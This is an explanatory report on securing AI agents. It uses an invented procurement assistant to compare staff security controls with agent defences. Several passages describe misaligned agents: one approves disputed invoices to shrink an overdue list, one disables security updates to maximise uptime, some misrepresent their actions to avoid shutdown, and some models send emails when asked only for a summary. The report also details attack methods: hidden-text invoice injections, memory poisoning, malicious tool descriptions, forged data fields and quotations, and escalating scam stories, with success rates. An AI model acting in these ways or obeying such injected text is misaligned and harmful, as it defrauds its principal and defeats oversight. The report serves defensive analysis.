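# Do security practices built for human users work on AI agents?

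## What are AI agents, and how do organisations secure human users?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as sending an email, running a command or querying a database. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Organisations now give agents access to mailboxes, files and payment systems, which they used to give mainly to staff. They have long experience of protecting themselves against staff who are deceived or disloyal, and the obvious approach is to apply the same practices to agents. How well that works depends on what an agent is and on the assumptions about people built into those practices.

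The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. The Forum, an association of AI developers, defines an agent as "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software, which equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The actions are discretionary because the agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, whereas a programmer decides in advance when and how a payroll program moves money.

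### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this happens inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. Each message in it has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

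The model then produces text, either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole history at each step, and when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

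The model can use a bank or a mail server only by writing a request, which ordinary software carries out. The request can therefore be checked before it is carried out. Whatever a tool returns, including text that strangers wrote, enters the same prompt as the principal's instructions.

### A procurement assistant

Take an invented company that buys parts from several hundred suppliers and has put an agent to work in its purchasing department. The company is the principal. The agent, a procurement assistant, has four permissions:

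- to read the email that reaches the department's mailbox, from suppliers and from anybody else who writes to it;
- to read the company's contracts;
- to send messages to colleagues and suppliers in the company's name;
- to approve payments in the finance system.

For example, when an invoice arrives by email, the model requests and reads the email, requests the matching contract, compares the prices, requests approval of the payment and sends the supplier a confirmation. This takes a few turns of the loop, and no person has to look at any of them.

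Security agencies worry about a similar agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together in May 2026, describes a procurement scenario in which an organisation gives an agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to reduce friction. The organisation evaluates these permissions only when it deploys the agent.

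### How the company would secure a clerk

Suppose the company hired a clerk for the same work, with the same four permissions. The company would apply its security controls to her in a familiar order. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) catalogues most of these controls.

Organisations begin by vetting people. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* reprints the catalogue's current rules on staff for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Under these rules, an organisation assigns a risk level to every position, screens people before authorising their access, and rescreens them under conditions it sets. Staff also sign an access agreement, and sign again when its terms change. Vetting makes sense because each person has their own past, and because character usually changes slowly enough for a check to still be informative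 months later.

On her first day, a clerk receives an account and a way to prove it is hers, such as a password. NIST expects someone to approve the account's creation, someone to manage it, and someone to tell the manager promptly when its holder moves or leaves. Organisations may wish to prohibit some types of account, including shared ones, which make it harder to tell who did what. Other login controls rely on the user having one body as well as one identity. An organisation can limit how many sessions an account runs at once. It can also show the clerk, at each login, when the account was last used, so that she can recognise a login that was not hers.

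Her job determines what her account lets her do. Access control means setting and enforcing rules about who may use which resources and how. In role-based access control, the organisation attaches permissions to a job function, and whoever holds the job gets them. This saves administrators from setting permissions person by person, although NIST warns that a role can also give people more access than they need. The principle of least privilege addresses this risk by requiring that a user or program have only the permissions its task needs. Managers review permissions periodically and when somebody changes jobs. Periodic reviews are enough if the job is stable. A purchasing clerk, for example, needs roughly the same files from one month to the next.

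Organisations also give staff security training, much of it about social engineering, which NIST defines as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information or taking a harmful action. Trainers teach staff to look for unexpected emails, strange grammar, or an unfamiliar sender who appears to be a known contractor. Some organisations simulate attacks on their own executives. The clerk also learns to report warning signs in colleagues, such as lasting job dissatisfaction and unexplained access to money. The training relies on her ability to notice something odd, remember next month what she learned today, and walk over to a colleague to ask whether the supplier really did change its bank.

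For a large payment, an employee's own approval may not be enough. Under what NIST calls dual authorisation, or two-person control, the system executes an action only after two authorised people have approved it. This is meant to reduce the risk from insiders who misuse their legitimate access, deliberately or not. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the chance of collusion, and asks organisations to consider the delay where public safety needs an immediate response. Dual authorisation depends on the second person using independent judgement, and on requests arriving at human speed, slowly enough for someone to read them.

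The company's systems also keep a log. Each entry should record what kind of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. Security staff compare the entries with a behavioural baseline, a record of an account's normal activity. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook of best practices, recommends such a baseline for both networks and members of the workforce. NIST's examples of atypical use are access at unusual times of day and from unusual places. Odd entries stand out largely because people sleep, keep office hours and can open only so many documents in an afternoon.

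Sanctions are the last step in securing human users, but most of their effect comes earlier, through deterrence. The rules that FedRAMP reprints require a formal sanctions process for individuals who break security policy. When someone's employment ends, the organisation disables their access, revokes their credentials and holds an exit interview. Users of US government systems see a login banner warning that the system may record what they do and that unauthorised use can bring criminal and civil penalties. The warning deters people who fear prosecution or losing their jobs. NIST requires the banner only where human users log in.

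Parts of the catalogue also cover software. NIST applies access control to "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as to users, extends least privilege to system processes, and includes service accounts, which software uses, among the ordinary account types. But administrators usually had in mind software like a nightly backup, which does the same thing every night and can't be persuaded to do anything else. The procurement assistant is also software, but like the clerk, it reads letters from strangers and decides what to do about them.

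### Manipulation, misalignment and error

The clerk might be fooled, or disloyal, or she might simply slip. The assistant can fail in corresponding ways.

Manipulation occurs when an outsider causes an agent to act against its principal's purposes. For example, a stranger emails an invoice in the name of a real supplier and says the supplier has changed banks, and an AI assistant approves a payment to the stranger's account. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the manipulation works through text that the model treats as instruction or authority.

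An agent is misaligned when its own goals or habits, rather than an outsider, lead it to act against its principal's purposes. For example, the company tells the assistant to keep the number of overdue invoices low, and the assistant starts approving invoices that the company disputes, because approval takes them off the list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn of behaviour closer to disloyalty, where an agent misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained.

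An agent can also make a mistake when no outsider interferes and its goal is right. For example, the assistant might fail to find the discount in a long contract, make up a plausible figure and pay the wrong sum. The six agencies attribute such mistakes to training, because developers typically train models to produce output that resembles what people rate highly, not to identify questions beyond the model's knowledge.

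Other sources define these categories differently. NIST distinguishes between adversarial attacks, backdoors deliberately planted in a model, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. If an outsider planted the backdoor, it counts as manipulation as defined above, even if this happened long before the company installed the agent. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" for consequential actions outside the intended scope of a deployment, whether the cause is a bad instruction, a prompt injection or errors that compound over many steps. This broad term is suitable for describing damage, which is the same whatever the cause, but it is less helpful for choosing a control.

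A rule in the finance system that allows payments only to bank accounts already on file would block the payment to the stranger. It would not catch the disputed invoices or the wrong discount, because the payee in those cases is genuine. Comparing every payment with the contract price would catch the wrong discount, but not a forged invoice for the correct amount. A filter that searches incoming mail for instructions planted by outsiders would not prevent failures that occur without such instructions.

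The failures also differ in what happens after a control blocks them. An agent that has misread a contract isn't trying to get around the control. But an outsider whose email fails can rewrite it and try again, and an agent with a wrong goal may reach the same end by another route that its permissions allow.

Some controls depend less on why an agent causes harm. The Forum points out that models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, whereas fixed rules suit the agent's tools and environment and can determine how far damage spreads. An injected instruction does little harm if the agent has narrow permissions in a closed environment, but the same instruction may expose private data if the agent can reach stored passwords. Such rules also limit damage from a misaligned or mistaken agent. They don't prevent harm from the actions they allow, and the procurement assistant has to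 be allowed to approve payments.

### Do the human practices translate?

Guidance on insider threats has so far paid little attention to AI agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, and the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The trade press article *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, from SecureWorld, points out that the guide does not assess the risk from agents or from the identities machines use to log in.

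Other organisations explicitly question whether these practices suit agents. In January 2026 NIST asked developers and security researchers whether existing cybersecurity practices may in some ways be inappropriate for agents. The Frontier Model Forum expects that monitoring strategies designed around human-initiated actions may prove insufficient as agents run longer and direct other agents. In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies wrote more generally that governance mechanisms "designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. That leaves open which of the clerk's controls would also work on the assistant, and against which of its failures.

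## How can an AI agent be turned against the person it works for?

An outsider can manipulate an AI agent without breaking into anything, by writing text that the agent reads while working and that gets it to use its permissions for the outsider's benefit. Developers have worked on this problem since 2022, when the term "prompt injection" came into use, and the newest models resist it much better than those of a year earlier. Nobody has eliminated it, because of the way language models take in text.

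### One stream of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. The model receives the prompt that the harness assembles, from the company's standing instructions to the latest tool result, as one long sequence of tokens. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence, and repeats this until it has written an answer or a request for a tool call.

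The role labels that rank the messages in a prompt are tokens too. The model has learned a tendency to respect them, but no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a supplier's email from influencing the next token just as the company's own instructions do. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces indirect prompt injection to the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data. Traditional software keeps code strictly separate from data, whereas an agent's prompt combines instructions and data.

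### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Programmers have met a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a website builds its query by pasting a visitor's entry into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. An attacker can read or change an entire database this way. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's entry separately as a value, so the database never runs the entry as a command.

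Processors have a comparable protection. A program's instructions and data sit in the same memory, and attackers used to insert instructions as data and get the processor to run them. Modern processors can mark an area of memory as data only and block anything stored there from running.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against expecting prompt injection to have the same kind of remedy as SQL injection, as many security professionals do. It argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests the wrong defence. A SQL database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data. It processes the two differently, so a rule can keep them apart. A language model does not make this distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

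Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over data, mark the data, or scan it for attacks. According to David C, all of these measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Scanning for known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. The NCSC therefore advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority, and to design the surrounding system so that a successful attack does little damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

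A future model could resist nearly every prompt injection, and David C writes only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. But the model's resistance would still be probabilistic, while a parameterised query prevents SQL injection every time. The history of SQL injection is also a reason not to wait for such a model. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL but few had protected themselves. It took years of data leaks before safer defaults made these attacks rare, and David C fears that companies now building AI models into most of their applications will repeat the pattern.

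### An injection, step by step

Suppose a stranger wants the procurement assistant to pay for goods that nobody ordered. The stranger emails the purchasing department under a name similar to a real supplier's, with a polite enquiry and a false invoice. The email also contains a passage meant for the assistant, perhaps in white text on a white background so that a person won't notice it. The passage looks like one of the company's own processing rules, and it exempts this kind of invoice from the contract check and the assistant's daily report.

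The email has no effect until a colleague asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. The model then requests the new emails, and the harness fetches them and adds their full text, including the hidden passage, to the prompt. The prompt then contains two sets of rules for handling an invoice, one from the company and one from the stranger.

A current model will usually keep to the company's rules. If it follows the stranger's instructions instead, its next output is a request to approve the payment. The harness passes this request to the finance system, which carries it out because the assistant's account has permission to approve payments. The assistant then tells the colleague that it has dealt with the invoices, without mentioning the false one.

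The stranger never needs a password, and all the software works as its makers intended. The stranger could also hide the passage in a contract, where it might sit for months until the assistant opens the file to check a price.

### Poisoned memory and compromised tools

If an agent starts each task with a fresh prompt, a planted email stops affecting it when the task ends. But many agents save notes in one session and add them to the prompt in later ones. If an injection in the email gets the agent to save a note, that note can keep affecting the agent after someone has deleted the email.

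The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in September 2024 with an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which he named SpAIware. ChatGPT can store facts about a user as "memories", and the model decides when to write one. Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page containing planted text, which led the model to save a memory instructing it to load an invisible image from his server in every later conversation and include the conversation in the image's web address. Each request for the image sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the server. Starting a new conversation didn't stop this, because ChatGPT loaded its memories into that one too.

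OpenAI responded by closing the channel through which the data left the app, but a web page could still cause the model to save a false memory. In the procurement assistant, the false memory might be that a supplier has changed banks, and payment for every later invoice from that supplier would go to the wrong account.

Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools, because the prompt contains the tools' descriptions. If a company installs a tool from an outside supplier, the supplier's description appears alongside the company's standing instructions, where a model is likely to give it more weight than it would give an email. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led a programming agent to read secret keys on the user's computer and pass them to the tool along with the numbers.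 A supplier can also change a description after the customer has reviewed and approved the tool.

A malicious tool may do harm without influencing the model. In September 2025 another security company, Koi Security, reported on a freely available package that let AI agents send email. After fifteen harmless versions, its developer had added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. If the procurement assistant used such a package, its correspondence about prices would leak even though the model had done exactly what the company asked. Resistance to injection would not prevent this, so the company has to check the software as it would any other supplier's program.

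### False data without instructions

Defences against injection mostly look for instructions where only data belongs. In July 2026 Choi and colleagues described an attack they call agent data injection, which contains no instructions.

When a tool returns an email, the result has several fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and the body. Punctuation, such as quotation marks and brackets, shows where each field ends. An attacker writes a body that imitates this punctuation, so that the model treats the rest of the body as a second email from someone else.

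Suppose a model's input consists of instructions *I*, trusted data *T* (such as the sender's address) and untrusted data *U* (such as the message body), and an attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. In an ordinary injection, the model responds roughly as if *A* were part of *I*, whereas in an agent data injection it responds as if *A* were part of *T*.

Suppose the company has told the procurement assistant to accept new bank details only when the supplier's known contact confirms them. A stranger's email could include what looks like a separate message from that contact, confirming the stranger's account. The assistant would apply the company's rule correctly and pay the stranger.

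Ordinary software handles this problem by "escaping" punctuation, which means adding a character that marks it as plain text. Conventional programs then treat it as plain text, but language models often don't. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on records in JSON, a common data format, and escaped punctuation misled them in 31% to 43% of cases. When the attackers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, which have no such function in JSON, GPT-5.2 still gave the false answer 39% of the time. These results are good evidence for the NCSC's argument. An SQL injection works only if the attacker's characters match the database's syntax exactly, so a programmer can neutralise those characters, whereas a language model can be misled by characters that only resemble the syntax.

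The researchers then tested whole agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with services such as email and banking. They used GPT-5.2 and compared 935 existing attacks that contained instructions with 108 of their own that contained only false data. The existing attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the new ones 49.1%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that searches incoming text for injections, detected none of the 108. A second AI model, which checked whether the agent's actions still fitted the user's request, let 94 of the 108 attacks through because the actions did fit the request and only the data behind them was false. One design that strictly tracks where data comes from stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without defenses.

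Products on the market had the same weakness. Choi and colleagues posted a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and formatted part of it to look like a separate comment by the project's maintainer. Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mistook it for a real one and ran the command it recommended. In another test, the user asked only for a summary of a product's reviews, one of which contained a fake "Read More" button. Claude in Chrome and two other web-browsing agents tried to click it and pressed the shop's real "Buy Now" button instead. The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which identifies buttons by random codes that an attacker can't guess.

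The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the danger of false data relative to planted instructions. The 935 planted-instruction attacks were already public, so developers could prepare their models for them, while the 108 false-data attacks were new. Developers may be able to train models against false data too. An attacker using false data must also know how an agent's tools format their results, but this is often easy to find out because many tools are open source and others run on a computer the attacker can inspect.

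### How often attacks succeed

The most extensive public evidence comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in late 2025 with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent carry out a specified harmful action and left no trace of it in the agent's final reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email caused an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

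Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that worked through tools, as the procurement assistant does, were easier to attack than agents that wrote code (4.8% against 2.5%). One attack used a false claim that the agent was inside a simulation, along with a fake control panel. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

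Dziemian and colleagues caution that these rates don't describe real-world attacks. Contestants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly what action they had to cause. A stranger who writes to the procurement assistant knows much less. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But contestants had to succeed in one turn, while a stranger can correspond with the assistant for weeks. Even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day and some of them are hostile.

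A rate per attempt also doesn't show how many different scenarios are vulnerable. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in one of every 200 attempts, but their successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For a company, the second number may be more useful, because an attacker who has found a weak point can use it again.

Later figures for the same model show how much the result depends on the measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded in 4.7% of cases, at least one of ten in 33.6%, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others the model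 resisted every attempt.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood every attack in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Models released since then do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Opus 5, released in July 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

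OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model themselves, and 97.13% against indirect injection. The lower score is the relevant one for an agent that reads email from other people. The remaining 2.87% and the 2.0% for Opus 5 don't show which model is safer, because the companies used different attacks and the Opus 5 figure allows the attacker 15 attempts.

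Progress has also been uneven within a single model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) supports this. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test the card reports, but the card also notes one respect in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. For example, a purchasing manager might copy a supplier's email into a message to the assistant and ask for a reply. The supplier's words then arrive as part of the manager's own message, with no label to set them apart.

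### Training, and attackers who adapt

Much of the improvement seems to come from training. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated examples in which low-priority text, such as a web page, conflicted with the developer's or user's instructions, then trained the model to respond as if it had never seen that text. Other researchers train models on inputs with a fixed layout, or with special markers around the data.

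The competition offers indirect evidence that such work matters more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between ability and resistance. They think a developer's training methods matter more. When they took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on others, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained specifically to resist injection, was still among the 13 that contestants defeated.

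Repeating old attacks is also a poor way to find out how safe a model is. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who used only those attacks would have measured a success rate of zero, even though people attacking Opus 4.5 directly succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios. The 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81% depending on the model. A fixed set of attacks covers only what earlier attackers thought of, usually against earlier models, while a real attacker can see what fails and change it.

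*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, using both automated search and people, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The human attacks came from a contest with ten models and five defences, which paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. In the contest, an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's real task, a stricter condition than the automated attacks had to meet.

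Developers have since moved towards tests that adapt. Anthropic uses an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work and has 100 attempts in each environment. It also lists a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, among its injection tests. Gray Swan repeated its competition several times in 2026 with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them, with the harness and its protections in place.

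A stranger who targets the procurement assistant can adapt too. They can't see the assistant's prompt, but they can pay for access to the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and test emails on it until one works. That email may still fail against the real assistant, because models don't respond the same way every time. Attacks that had succeeded once in the competition often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. If the email fails, the stranger can send it again.

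## Is deceiving an agent like deceiving an employee?

Fraudsters usually deceive purchasing clerks with a plausible story, such as that the supplier has changed banks, the director has already approved the order, or the payment is due today. Many attacks on AI agents now use similar stories. If agents fall for them in the same way people do, a company could protect an AI procurement agent much as it protects a clerk, by training it and calling the supplier to verify requests.

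### From hidden commands to plausible stories

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. Early injections could be as simple as a command added to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers began to surround the command with a believable context. One email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, mentions a meeting last Thursday and lists some ordinary personnel tasks. One task is to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system, and the email claims that the assistant is fully authorised to do so. When OpenAI tested the email with a user request for ChatGPT to research the day's messages about new employees, the attack worked half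 the time.

OpenAI concludes that filters on incoming text will usually miss such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It suggests thinking of the agent as a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to that employee, so the employer's software limits how much the employee can refund. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those for the agent.

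The company had already compared prompt injection with scams in December 2025, writing that neither is likely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison misleading. The comparison fits what attackers now write, but a model's ability to resist a fraudster's story seems to be separate from its ability to resist a planted command.

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated user's money and accounts. Another model played an attacker who posed as a relative, a colleague or an official and talked to the agent over many turns. On the Chinese-language tasks, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 84.3%. Like con artists who target people, attackers often asked for a trivial sum first, such as a 50-yuan registration fee, and then for thousands. This worked because the agents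 judged each request separately.

The researchers then had the attacker add commands, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. A clerk who heard such an order from a caller would become suspicious, and Claude Opus 4.6 likewise became harder to deceive, with the attack success rate falling from 35.0% to 15.6%. But the rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6. A company that has tested its assistant only against fraudulent stories therefore knows little about how well it resists commands.

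Agents also differ from one another in which stories they believe. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had a model write phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that ask for secrets or a harmful action, and revise its approach after seeing how each agent responded. Emails that seemed to continue existing work were the most likely to escape detection. In one, a supposed colleague thanks the recipient for an update, refers to Thursday's meeting and asks for a password-like token to finish the job. Urgency and appeals to authority made detection more likely. GPT-5.4 caught a quarter of the emails that appealed to existing work, but caught all of them when the researchers replaced that appeal with authority and urgency. The batches were small, but *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found that appeals to consistency with earlier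 commitments were among the most effective ways to persuade agents.

### What makes a request legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that developers look for the wrong thing when they search for instructions hidden in data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious instruction, but the request is legitimate only if the head of department really approved it. A defence that stops the agent from relying on anything in the email will also block refunds that have genuine approval.

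They propose to judge such requests by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosing information to taking actions:

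- the sender, who makes the request;
- the receiver, who gets the result of the action;
- the subject, whose data or interests are at stake;
- the information type, which here includes the kind of action requested;
- the transmission principle, the condition that permits the action, such as the principal's consent.

An attacker supplies a false value for one of these parameters that, if true, would make the action right. A stranger who writes to the procurement assistant as a supplier's accountant falsifies the sender, while one who writes that the purchasing manager has agreed to a payment falsifies the transmission principle. On this view, the crude command to ignore previous instructions is the same kind of attack as the forged approval, because in both the writer claims an authority they lack.

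### The May 2026 experiments

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails that were identical except for one clause. In one email, the clause asserted authority, for example by saying that company policy had already cleared the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it only said that an automated reply would be fine.

The researchers tested whether two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish the authority emails from the neutral ones. They measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen authority email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. A better detector might detect the clause, but it couldn't determine from the email alone whether the policy existed.

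The researchers then gave two models an email tool and a user's request. Under "restrictive delegation", the user asked only for a summary, so the model should not have sent any email. Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the authority emails. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2%.

These figures are better evidence that the models overstep requests than that they are deceived. The models also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the neutral emails, so the false claim of authority added only three or four percentage points. SecAlign's training may have taught it to resist familiar injection patterns without teaching it what the user had authorised. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied without authorisation to fewer than 1% of the prepared authority emails.

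Sonnet did much worse against an attacker that could adapt. Another instance of Sonnet wrote the emails, and a judge model explained after each failure what had gone wrong. The attacker had three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. It usually forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it below the new email, with a casual remark that the assistant handles such replies. When a sender simply claimed to have approval, Sonnet had recognised that the claim came from the sender, but it mistook the forged quotation for the user's words.

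The test favoured the attacker, which could read the agent's standing instructions. Those instructions told the agent to take actions that seemed appropriate without asking the user. An attack counted as a success if the agent sent an email, which is a much smaller step than approving a payment. The 96.7% therefore applies to an agent that has to decide from the text it is given.

Forged facts worked better than arguments, at least against Sonnet. When the researchers told the attacker to argue only from consequences, such as the loss of an important client, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0%, although it sometimes broke this rule by inventing the user's consent.

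### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email might say that the purchasing manager has approved a rush order. The manager may really have approved it, or a stranger may have made the approval up. If the assistant sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must behave the same way in both.

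Suppose a false approval and a genuine one look the same to the assistant, and let *p* be the probability that it carries out the order. If the approval is false, it wrongly carries out the order with probability *p*. If the approval is genuine, it wrongly blocks the order with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The same is true of a more intelligent model, because it would also lack the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

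The mathematics is sound, but it covers only pairs of situations that look identical to the agent, and it doesn't prove that such pairs exist in every deployment. It also doesn't specify how much harm each error does. Holding back a genuine order may delay the company by a day, while paying a stranger may lose it the whole sum, so the company can set *p* to zero for large payments and use the delay to find out more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity, because it makes the two situations look different to the agent.

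### Checking the claim somewhere else

Companies already verify requests to prevent payment fraud. When a supplier emails to say it has changed banks, a clerk calls the number in the company's own records, because a number in a fraudulent email would reach the fraudster. Managers approve large orders inside the finance system, or sign them digitally with a secret key that nobody else holds. Some requests need confirmation through a second channel, so an attacker would have to control both.

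For these claims, the assumption behind the impossibility argument no longer holds. Even if a forged quotation from the purchasing manager convinces the assistant, it fails if the finance system accepts only a signed approval. Most of what a fraudster wants from the procurement assistant depends on a few facts, such as who owns a bank account and who approved an order. The company can decide in advance how to check each of them.

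The checks don't cover everything the assistant reads. A signature shows that the manager's key approved the order, but not that the manager knew the truth, and calling a genuine supplier won't expose its invoice for parts it never delivered. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each check covers only some of them. Phoning to verify every email would also take more time than the assistant saves. The argument therefore still applies to the many small decisions that nobody checks, such as whether to tell a caller when a contract ends.

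A second channel helps only if it is independent of the first. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email that tried to manipulate them, recognised the attempt and refused. They compared notes on the chat service Discord and took their agreement as confirmation. But they could check identities only on the platforms an attacker might have compromised, and neither seriously considered that the email could be genuine.

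He and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker controls the second channel. At the two easier levels of their benchmark, the agent could contact the relatives in the attacker's story, who truthfully denied it. At the third level it couldn't reach anyone, and at the fourth an accomplice answered and confirmed the story. Some agents that made the call then went ahead with more confidence than before.

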